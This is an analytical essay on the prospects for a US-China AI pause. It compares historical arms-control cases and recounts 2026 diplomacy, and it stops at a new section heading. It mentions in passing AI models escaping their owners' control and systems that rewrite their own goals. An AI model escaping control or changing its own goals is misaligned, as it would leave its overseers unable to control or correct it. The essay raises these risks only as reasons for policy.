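Rivals have limited their weapons without trusting each other. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, American strategists of the early nuclear age, gave the standard explanation in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which Michael Krepon quotes in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009). They wrote that a country's military relation with its potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition". Both sides want to avoid a war that neither intends, to spend less on arms and to limit the damage if war comes. Krepon also recalls that their contemporary Donald Brennan set a stricter test, that arms control should remove more danger than it introduces. Critics who expect an AI pause to lead to secret projects and a faster race are in effect predicting that it would fail that test.

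### Why arms control is rare

If enemies share these interests, they should limit arms often, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the main obstacle is that inspections that prove compliance can also show a rival where to attack. Fear of cheating, the usual explanation, is incomplete in their view because a government can dispel that fear by letting inspectors in.

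In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches it. The outcome depends on five quantities:

- λ is the chance that secret work succeeds within one period.
- τ is the chance that the rival detects work that has not yet succeeded.
- *S* is the value that a deal saves by avoiding an arms race or a war.
- *G* is the gain from succeeding, compared with the punishment for getting caught.
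- *k* is the cost of the attempt.

Leaving out a small discount for delay, a deal deters cheating if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

The faster a breakout can succeed, the more closely the other side has to watch. Suppose the gain is five times the saving and the attempt costs nothing. If secret work has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in each period, the rival needs at least a 21 per cent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 10 per cent, the rival needs at least a 44 per cent chance of detection.

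A second condition limits how open the watched state can safely be. If inspectors learn too much, their government may prefer to use the knowledge in an attack or an arms race. No deal is possible when deterring cheating requires more openness than is safe.

Coe and Vaynman find that without this security cost, two states can always make a deal, however fast a breakout would be. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would gain no more than it could have gained without a deal, and both sides would save the cost of arming in the meantime. This result assumes that the other side could respond as quickly as it would have without the deal. An AI pause might break that assumption, since a laboratory that has stopped capability work may need time to restart. Gan's model of a pause, by contrast, counts the resources that monitoring uses but omits its security cost.

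Coe and Vaynman's starkest example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mainly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that had hidden the programmes. That office also guarded Saddam, and the CIA, which was helping his opponents, had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003. An AI laboratory that turned inspectors away could likewise be hiding a training run or protecting its models from theft, and outsiders would struggle to tell which.

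The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles shows one way to verify compliance without exposing secrets. American negotiators first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories. They devised a sensor for factory exits that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the design of permitted ones. Engineers working on AI chip verification want something similar for computation.

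Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they examine account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the contests, not how much of the arming better inspections could have prevented. Their theory is also better at explaining why rivals make agreements than why they leave them, and most of the history below is about why they left.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

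After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build battleships. In February 1922 they signed a treaty with France and Italy that limited the total tonnage of each country's capital ships, the largest warships. *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924), the official text, gives ceilings of 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

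With a few exceptions, the five countries also agreed to start no capital ships for ten years. The United States agreed to scrap 15 finished ships and 13 unfinished ones, although it could turn two of the hulls into aircraft carriers. These were real sacrifices because the ships were already built or under construction. The London treaty of 1930 extended the pause in building to the end of 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

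The 1922 treaty had no inspections. Each government had to report when it laid a ship's keel and how large the ship would be, and the others relied on spies and newspapers to check. They could do this because battleships are enormous and shipyards built them in the open. Coe and Vaynman report that the British Admiralty thought inspection of the number of ships and the size of their guns "clearly unnecessary". Small excesses in tonnage could escape notice, but they would not have changed the balance of power.

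The Admiralty was too confident that it could detect ships far over the treaty limit. In 1937, after the treaty had lapsed, Japan began building the battleship *Yamato*, which displaced more than 60,000 tons, and foreign navies greatly underestimated her size. Outsiders could detect a ship more easily than they could measure it. A country watching data centres from abroad would have a similar difficulty, since satellites can show that a site is large but not what its chips are computing.

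The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to making bombers, and conscription gave France and other countries a reserve of trained men. Inspections could have worked, because the Allies had already supervised German disarmament closely. But Britain resisted them, partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen. France might then have doubted Britain's guarantee to defend it against Germany. American officials feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

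Competition also moved into ships below the treaty's capital-ship threshold of 10,000 tons and an 8-inch gun. The treaty did not limit their total number, and the powers began a race in cruisers. They needed further conferences in 1927 and 1930 to deal with it. A limit on training runs above a certain size would give AI companies a similar reason to put their effort into runs just below that size, or into better methods.

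Japan had asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage but accepted 60. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan's naval minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw an advantage in accepting because the Americans would have to shrink a fleet that threatened Japanese interests. The United States, Britain and Japan also promised not to build new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which made the lower ratio safer for Japan.

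By 1934 Japan's government no longer accepted the bargain. According to *Full Security*, a newspaper report from that December, it held that the ratio no longer protected the country and that all powers should have a common upper limit. On 29 December Japan gave the two years' notice the treaty required. Its ambassador's note, reprinted in the *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), ended the treaty after 31 December 1936. Hull (1934), the American Secretary of State, replied in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* that nations with different defensive needs were entitled to equal security, which equal armaments would not provide.

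A freeze on AI compute would raise the same dispute more sharply. Japan left an agreement that gave it three-fifths of the American tonnage, and the Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese laboratories have only about a sixteenth of the American compute. The ratio was not the only reason Japan left, since its politics had also changed by 1934. Still, Beijing would probably want either a ceiling that rose faster for China or something valuable in return, as Japan got with the limits on Pacific bases.

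The naval powers had far more time to respond than AI rivals would. The treaty's schedule allowed three years to build a capital ship. Counting the two years' notice required to end the treaty, a rival had about five years before a ship that Japan started after it ended could enter service. Gan estimates that an AI breakout would take at most 12 months, and less as compute grows. The treaty also called for a conference on technical developments after eight years. If AI methods kept improving threefold a year, the same chips would do about 6,600 times as much work after that long.

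### The nuclear test moratorium

Between 1958 and 1961 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended nuclear testing without a treaty requiring it. Fallout from atmospheric tests had alarmed people around the world, and testing also drove the arms race. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop if the others did. In August President Eisenhower offered a one-year suspension from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban were to begin in Geneva. Both sides hurried through more tests first, and the Soviet Union carried out its last two in early November.

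The moratorium then held for 34 months, although it rested on public statements that each government could withdraw. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, promising only to announce any new tests in advance. The Geneva talks stalled over verification. Monitors could detect explosions in the atmosphere from far away, but they could not always tell small underground ones from earthquakes. Washington wanted inspections on Soviet territory, but Moscow feared they would be used for espionage.

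France, which had not promised to stop nuclear testing, tested its first bomb in February 1960 and three more over the next 14 months. Soviet leaders complained that a Western ally was testing while they were not. Two countries that paused AI development together could face a similar problem if an ally of one of them continued. The ally's results might reach that country, and the other would have reason to suspect its rival of using the ally to get around the pause.

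In July 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists to prepare new tests. He announced the decision at the end of August, and the first explosion followed on 1 September. Within about two months the Soviet Union carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest in history, at roughly 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks after the first Soviet test but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962.

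Khrushchev broke the nuclear test moratorium openly, so better detection of explosions would not have saved it. The Soviet Union gained its advantage by preparing the tests in secret. A government could break an AI pause the same way, by secretly getting its chips, data and engineers ready, then announcing that it was leaving and starting several large training runs at once. Inspectors would need to watch for such preparations, and each side would have to keep its own ability to restart, since in Gan's model even a two-month delay shortens the time a pause can hold.

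The moratorium still stopped hundreds of possible explosions for nearly three years, and the negotiations led to a treaty in 1963 that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The fallout largely stopped. But the treaty left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify, and both superpowers went on testing underground and developing warheads for decades. If governments banned only the kinds of AI work they could see, they might similarly reduce some harms while development continued.

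### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Governments began signing it in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It did not provide for routine inspections. A state that suspected another of breaking the treaty could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

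President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969. The United States had nuclear weapons for deterrence, and his advisers thought biological weapons were unreliable on the battlefield. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention therefore required the United States to give up little, and it might stop other countries from acquiring a cheap weapon of mass destruction. In the terms used for AI, Nixon practised parallel restraint and then asked other countries to make it binding.

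The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention and greatly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that also made vaccines and medicines. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but did not understand the programme's scale until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged the Soviet violation in 1992.

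The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program, which continued after Moscow signed the 1972 ban, is the strongest precedent for critics who expect China to sign and cheat. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the program's Biopreparat agency, wrote after defecting that his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, the Americans had no way to prove that they had stopped. A Chinese official could doubt an American AI pause in the same way, especially if the US military ran secret laboratories.

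Biological work is hard to police because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same equipment. Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials said it would not catch determined cheats and would put defence research and business secrets at risk. These objections correspond to Coe and Vaynman's two conditions, that inspections be strong enough to reassure and not too intrusive to accept.

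Research on AI training methods resembles biological work more than shipbuilding, because it is easy to hide and the same result can be used in a commercial product or a forbidden model. An agreement that checked only large training runs would not restrict this research.

### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

By the autumn of 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up, with thousands of short-range nuclear weapons spread across its republics. A failed coup in August had raised doubts about who controlled them. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from around the world and remove the short-range nuclear weapons from its ships and attack submarines. He acted without waiting for a treaty and called on Moscow to do the same.

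Mikhail Gorbachev answered eight days later with similar cuts and a one-year halt to nuclear testing. Bush and Yeltsin announced further measures in January 1992. Together the two sides took many thousands of weapons out of service, faster than negotiators could have agreed on definitions and inspections.

These steps included no inspections, and American officials later said that Russia had not carried out all of its pledges. The United States kept its cuts anyway, partly because the weapons had lost most of their purpose. Soviet forces were leaving Eastern Europe, and nuclear artillery used there would have struck countries that were now friendly. Bush could also make the cuts without matching cuts from Moscow and still leave the United States safer.

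*Enemies in Agreement*, a 2026 book by Vaynman, finds that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible, according to the summary in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. If that is right, a political opening for AI restraint could appear suddenly, and governments that had drafted nothing would miss it.

The exchange is a good model for AI limits that each country wants anyway, such as safeguards against models escaping or the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. It fits poorly with giving up the most capable systems, because a government that believed those systems would decide its future could not give them up as it would surplus artillery.

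### What the cases have in common

The last row of the table describes a joint AI pause as the evidence stands in late 2026.

| Case | Shared danger | Equality of the parties | Visibility of forbidden work | Speed of breakout | What each side lost by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaty | Ruinous cost and a possible war | Japan had 60% of the American and British ceiling | High for building a ship, lower for its exact size | Years | Little at first, because everyone saved money |
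| Test moratorium | Fallout and a faster arms race | Three nuclear powers, with the United States ahead in numbers | High in the atmosphere, low for small underground tests | Weeks after secret preparation | New warhead designs |
| Biological weapons | Uncontrolled disease | Same rules, but only the United States had really stopped | Very low | Already under way | Little for Washington, a valued weapon for Moscow |
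| Nuclear initiatives | Theft or unauthorised use as the Soviet Union collapsed | Large arsenals on both sides | Partial | Fast if the warheads survived | Little, because the weapons had lost their purpose |
| AI pause | Loss of control, though its likelihood is disputed | American laboratories have about 16 times the compute | High for large data centres, low for training methods | Months | Revenue, military uses and possibly a decisive lead |

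Rivals faced a shared danger in every case, but the danger alone never produced restraint. It gave them a reason to talk without removing the advantage of continuing their weapons programs. Soviet leaders resumed nuclear testing even though they knew about fallout, and Soviet scientists made weapons from diseases they handled themselves, after their government had promised not to.

The outcomes fit better with how much each side lost by holding back. The naval powers saved money, and Bush gave up weapons he no longer needed. The nuclear test moratorium ended when Khrushchev decided he wanted tests more than restraint. By this measure, an AI pause looks unpromising, because both countries expect large gains from better models. Those gains would look smaller to a government that expected to lose control of the next generation of models.

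What the parties chose to limit depended mostly on what they could detect. Governments limited battleships and atmospheric nuclear tests but left out aircraft and underground tests, which rivals could not detect. The exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned weapons that were hard to detect and which the Soviet Union violated on a vast scale. By this standard, AI negotiators should begin with large data centres and assume that research on methods will continue.

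Unequal limits seem to be less of an obstacle to reaching an agreement than to keeping it. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted a lower ceiling on its battleships than the United States and Britain for more than a decade, but resentment of the unequal terms gave later Japanese leaders a reason to leave.

Four cases cannot establish which of five conditions matters most. A reader who knows how each case ended can easily find a condition that seems to explain it, and a different selection of cases could point to a different condition. Restraint that nobody recorded and talks that never became public are also missing. The history can show that a course of action is possible or that a safeguard has failed, but not how likely an AI agreement would be to hold.

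### Whether AI is like a nuclear weapon

Supporters of AI agreements often start from the example of nuclear arms control. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that superintelligence would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Gan cites a 2023 study by Baker that draws on nuclear verification to design AI treaties and stresses quick detection and rules that change with the technology. The analogy is strongest for hardware because advanced chips, like enriched uranium, come from a few expensive plants, and inspectors can count them.

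Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, rejected the comparison with weapons in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the combustion engine. Countries have not negotiated limits on electricity as they have on weapons. Horowitz's description fits most AI well, but it fits less well if a superintelligence could give its owner control over everyone else or escape from its owner.

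The difference in ownership is harder to dismiss. States own battleships and warheads and can scrap them without depriving anyone of a product. Private companies own frontier AI, and a government that stopped them would lose tax revenue and face lawsuits and lobbying. But Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to reveal fewer military secrets when civilian firms own the sites, so a commercial American data centre may be easier to open to inspectors than a weapons factory. The same inspection would be more sensitive in China, whose political system is more closed.

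Limits are also harder to design when a technology has civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states do not want to lose the civilian ones. Inspectors need more intrusive access when the two uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is used throughout the armed forces and the economy. AI has both problems, since the same model can write software for a bank and search for weaknesses in a rival's network.

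Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles instead of trying to distinguish military ones from civilian ones. Spies could have checked compliance without inspections, but people would have lost their cars, lorries and tractors. A general halt to large AI training runs would similarly spare inspectors from having to know what a run was for. It would be much less disruptive than a vehicle ban if people could keep using existing models, though that exception would bring back some of the difficulty of telling permitted computation from forbidden computation.

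The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which Gan also cites, shows that governments can phase out a commercial product. It ended most production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and nearly every country took part. But manufacturers could sell substitutes, often at a profit. AI companies have no obvious substitute for a more capable model, unless governments and customers decide to pay for safer models.

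Verifying destruction is also harder for software than it was in any of the four historical cases. A scrapped battleship cannot be restored from a copy, but an engineer can store a trained model on a few drives and move it abroad. Destroying a model therefore proves little unless inspectors know where every copy is. Training a successor still requires scarce physical chips, so an agreement could restrict new models much more reliably than it could eliminate existing ones.

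## What Washington and Beijing have said and done

Past rivals mostly gave up what they could spare, so the conduct of the American and Chinese governments is some guide to what they would give up now. That conduct is easy to over-interpret, because officials use the same warm words for talking about the risks of AI, limiting how people use it, and slowing its development. Mutual restraint means only the last of these, which is also the only one that would require much sacrifice from their own laboratories.

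| Date | Occasion | Talks about risk | Limits on use | Slowing of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva | First government talks on AI | None | None |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi meet in Peru | General statement on AI risks | Humans to decide on the use of nuclear weapons | None |
| May 2026 | Summit in Beijing | Agreement to hold a formal dialogue | None | None |
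| September 2026 | Summit in Washington | A dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | None | None |
| November 2026 | Meeting in Shenzhen | Calls for more coordination | Spoken understanding on military decisions | None |

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, under President Biden. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another round. Much of the disagreement has persisted, with Washington preferring to discuss dangerous uses of AI and Beijing repeatedly returning to the controls that hold back its industry.

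AI came up again at the Beijing summit of 13–15 May 2026. Avcioglu (2026) reports that Bessent promised a best-practices protocol meant to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit lists 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm exports, but does not mention AI. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026).

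Keeping models from non-state actors would burden China more than the United States, though it would not slow any laboratory. The developer of an open-weight model cannot choose who downloads it, and the Center for American Progress notes that Beijing has put open models at the centre of its global AI strategy. The leading American laboratories keep their best models closed. Xi called in a speech for AI to be "secure and controllable", which some experts took as a hint that China might restrict its open models. Xi did not offer to do this, but it would be a real concession.

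Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September to prepare the next summit. Bessent said the meeting focused on trade and AI, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Before the talks, the American side had suggested that AI companies in both countries should "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks. Trump himself wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China did too, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports. Xi said at the White House that AI must always remain under human control.

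ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints each government's announcement, and the two passages are almost identical. They set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither mentions the speed of development. The Chinese version uses "AI" where the American one uses "SI", which is hard to reconcile with the White House's claim that Beijing had agreed to the new term.

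The incident channel could help a future agreement by letting a government that suspected its rival of cheating ask about it before retaliating. For now the channel is mostly a plan, and Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what either side would have to disclose. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs at the summit, although analysts thought working groups might stop disputes from escalating.

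Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue's purpose in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, but warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would help prepare for restraint, because two governments would struggle to agree to stop at a dangerous capability if they measured it differently, but exchanging methods does not oblige anyone to hold back a model that fails.

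Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI, and Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. It is unclear whether the dialogue itself met. The White House had promised the next exchange "by November", and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took this to mean the presidents' meeting. In early December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reported that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up on AI in Shenzhen, and that the status of the dialogue and the channel was unclear.

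The two governments met through other channels in the same weeks. The Board of Trade, which the presidents created in May, met for the first time on 13 November, by video (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Military officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters at sea (The Korea Times, 2026, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*). AI is a newer and harder subject, so a slow start need not mean bad faith, but both governments can organise a meeting quickly when they want one.

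### What the two sides have refused

Bessent said on 8 September 2026 that the United States could not pause because the Chinese would not. NDTV Profit quotes him without the "because": "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." The difference matters a little, since that word was the only sign that Chinese restraint might change American policy. His other remarks that day suggest it would not. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he said, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. In the models of the race, a government that believes this puts the winner's advantage close to its maximum, and would keep a joint pause only if it thought a catastrophe very likely or far worse than defeat.

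Bessent was speaking at an event held by Breitbart News, a right-wing American outlet. His remarks seemed aimed at Americans who object to data centres near their homes, and China is a convenient argument in that dispute. He was not answering a Chinese offer, so the speech is better evidence of how the administration defends its AI policy at home than of how it would respond to a concrete proposal from Beijing.

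Asked on 14 September about Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, and that all parties should work together, the Los Angeles Times reports. He did not directly say whether AI should develop more slowly. Amodei had also urged Washington to keep restricting chip sales to China, so Guo may have been rejecting that and leaving the question of pace open. He may equally have been avoiding the question, since agreeing to a slowdown would bind Chinese companies and rejecting one would damage Beijing's image as the responsible party.

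Trump made the broadest refusal on 19 November, when he told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, China, that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). A deal between two countries might not count as "globalist", but a halt to frontier development would certainly be a way to "control" the technology.

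After the summit he sounded more flexible. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him telling Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". The next day he spoke of "joint guardrails" and added that "whoever wins SI wins". These statements are compatible if the guardrails are cheap. They leave room for testing, incident reports and limits on military use, but very little for a pause, because some of the most valuable companies in the United States would bear the cost.

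The plainest Chinese refusals came from researchers at a forum in Hong Kong. None of them spoke for the government, although The Free Press Journal called them "Chinese leaders" in its headline. The most senior, Gao Wen, directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI. "Development is paramount," he said. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace of development rather than powerful people with vested interests.

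Gao did think that restrictions should apply to one kind of system, those that could exceed their original design or rewrite their own goals. Many Western advocates of restraint fear similar systems. The moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they set for it. If he is right, a rule this narrow, which applies only once a system becomes dangerous, may take effect too late.

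### What Beijing wants first

The best indication of China's terms is a post that the state broadcaster CCTV published around the beginning of September, while the two governments were preparing for their talks. Observers widely took it as a statement of China's conditions, although the government did not issue it as one. The Center for American Progress quotes a translation of the post, which sets out two conditions.

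One demand is that the two sides separate genuine security threats from technological competition. This is reasonable but would be very hard to do. On the day Bessent ruled out a pause, American security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others of extracting billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, from American models. Washington presented this as a security matter. China's commerce ministry answered that many AI companies use this technique, known as distillation, and that the United States was pursuing a monopoly. Much the same argument would arise over any model good at both writing commercial software and breaking into networks.

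An escaped model is a simpler case, because neither country gains from it. The Center for American Progress therefore suggests that Washington begin by briefing Chinese officials on the Hugging Face attack and letting them ask questions. The two sides could define a genuine threat narrowly at first, then widen the definition. Agreeing on even a narrow definition would take work, because Chinese writers define "loss of control" in many ways, as the researcher Zilan Qian has pointed out.

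The other condition is that any rules must apply to American companies first. The CCTV post says that before Washington asks China to restrict releases or disclose risks, it should investigate companies such as Anthropic, publish what their "identification mechanisms" are for and how they work, and have outsiders audit them. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States has already done most of this. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, and Illinois will require independent audits of frontier developers from January 2028. American rules are also stricter for American companies, because the administration's framework for approving new models exempts open Chinese models.

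That assessment is too generous on one point. The administration has kept its framework secret, although the post asks Washington to prove that its rules work equally well on American companies. A Chinese official cannot check whether American rules bind American companies without knowing what the rules are. Washington would lose little by publishing the framework, and doing so would test whether the condition was sincere.

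The Center also mentions a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. This is the closest either side has come to suggesting a limit on development. If both countries tested for a capability and prohibited it, that would be a narrow capability ceiling. But regulation is only "possible" under the proposal, so neither country would be committed to it. Nothing published about the later talks shows that the Americans took up the proposal.

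### Chip controls and an offer of restraint

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips. The new rules limit Chinese companies' remote access to chips and servers, including those they rent in data centres abroad, and increase scrutiny of exports to several other countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected (Global Times, 2026). Bessent had been organising the AI dialogue with China, and his department helped write the rules with the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

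The restrictions undermine an offer of restraint. They already slow China down and set American laboratories back much less than a pause would, so Washington has less reason to make concessions in return for a Chinese promise to slow down. They also make a joint freeze on computing power harder for Beijing to accept, because each new restriction lowers the level at which China would have to stop. Beijing has reason to refuse any limit until it knows how far the restrictions will go.

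The rule's timing also affects trust, because officials in Beijing could reasonably infer that talks do not protect them from further controls. American officials would answer that the rule closed a gap in an existing policy, and that they had never promised to suspend it. Both can be right, because the September agreement covered risks and incidents but not chips.

Washington could in principle trade away its restrictions on chip exports, since the two governments already bargain over export controls. In May China agreed to address American concerns about shortages of rare earths and other critical minerals, whose export it restricts. But chips may be losing their value in such bargaining. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said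 on 20 November that Chinese orders for it were scarce because China was building its own chips. He thought Chinese chips were "probably many years behind". If so, Beijing would still gain from access to better American ones, but it would be cautious about relying on a supply that Washington could cut off again.

Each country wants to prevent the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over it, according to Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute in an Associated Press story. That aim makes a pause harder to verify over time. Outsiders can estimate how many advanced chips China has bought from Nvidia or rented abroad, but they know less about what Huawei and its suppliers make at home. As export controls push China towards its own chips, inspectors can learn less from sales records, and an agreement would depend more on access to Chinese factories.

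Amodei defends the controls by arguing that a larger lead would let the United States slow down safely. On the present record, it is doubtful that an American government would use the lead that way. Bessent described the aim on 20 November by saying, "We must stay ahead."

### Whether talks need a lead or parity

Bessent thinks the American lead makes the talks possible. Avcioglu reports that in Beijing on 14 May he said he doubted such talks would be taking place if China had an equally large lead. The reasoning is that the country ahead can discuss safety without fearing that it will lose the race by doing so, and the country behind will listen because it wants to learn what the other knows.

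Others expect serious talks only when China has comparable capability. Until then, they argue, the United States has little to gain from a limit that binds both sides, and China would be accepting permanent second place by agreeing to one. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators made a related claim before the September summit, saying that Washington wanted to talk because the gap was narrowing and it feared losing its lead.

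The claim about Washington's motives does not fit the measurements very well, since most of them put Chinese models several months behind throughout 2026. But people can fear losing even when measurements show them ahead. Qian describes a lasting anxiety in Washington, where people treat Chinese ambitions as achievements and Chinese resources as useful capabilities, and so conclude that China is about to win regardless of test results. This anxiety is also a problem for Bessent's view. If no lead ever feels safe, a longer one will not make the United States readier to slow down, and it will always have a reason to get further ahead first.

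The historical evidence is mixed on whether parity makes rivals more likely to agree to restraint. The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on limiting long-range missiles in 1969, when the Soviet Union had nearly caught up in numbers. But Japan accepted a smaller fleet than its rivals in 1922, and the superpowers stopped nuclear tests in 1958 while the United States was ahead. The results of formal models are also mixed, since in them parity makes a pause easier to keep but a race harder to leave.

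The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of talks. The meetings of 2026 show that a leading country will discuss risk with a follower, but not that it will negotiate a limit on its own development, which the United States has not done. The greater danger is that Washington will wait for a larger lead before it slows down while Beijing waits for a smaller gap, in which case there may never be a time that suits both. A limit that began later, or one that let China catch up partway under inspection, might avoid this problem, but neither government has publicly proposed one.

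American officials say they want a stable relationship with China. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said on 1 December that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China", though it insisted on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific. He was talking about military strategy rather than AI. If the administration applies the same standard to AI, it will be more willing to accept a deal with China than parity.

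### Refusals as bargaining positions

No public record up to early December 2026 shows either government committing to slow the development of AI, but this may not mean that they are unwilling. A government that hoped for something in return would weaken its bargaining position by announcing that it wanted to slow down anyway. Bessent's refusal could be an opening position meant to get China to move first, and the conditions in the CCTV post could also be an opening position. Governments also make offers in private, and successful talks on a subject this sensitive might stay secret for months.

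Refusals can also be sincere, and in public a sincere refusal sounds the same as an insincere one. What officials do is better evidence than what they say, especially when it requires a sacrifice, and their actions so far give little reason to expect a joint slowdown. With the chip rules of 16 November, Washington chose to compete harder when delay would have been easy and would have pleased Beijing. It has held back some American models, but for its own reasons and without asking China for anything. China's published conditions would restrict American companies before Chinese ones.

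There is weaker evidence in the other direction. Both governments have put the subject on the agenda of three summits in one year. Xi has repeatedly said that AI must stay under human control, and Trump, who wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" in September, spoke of joint guardrails in November. This suggests that both leaders see a shared danger worth discussing, but it does not show that either would give up capability to reduce it.

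The most direct test would be to ask China whether it is open to ways of pacing development, as the Center for American Progress urged the American delegation to do before the September talks. The published accounts do not show that anyone asked. Trump expects to see Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty reported in *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). A fixed date for the AI dialogue would show that the talks about risk were continuing, but only an offer to limit training or research, stating what was wanted in return, would be evidence of willingness to slow down.

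## Unwritten and parallel restraint

Neither government has offered in writing to slow its AI development, so if the two hold back soon, they will probably do it without a treaty. In 1960, the United States and the Soviet Union were keeping an unwritten halt to nuclear tests, and that year the strategist Thomas Schelling explained how enemies can restrain themselves without a formal agreement.

### Settling on a limit without talks

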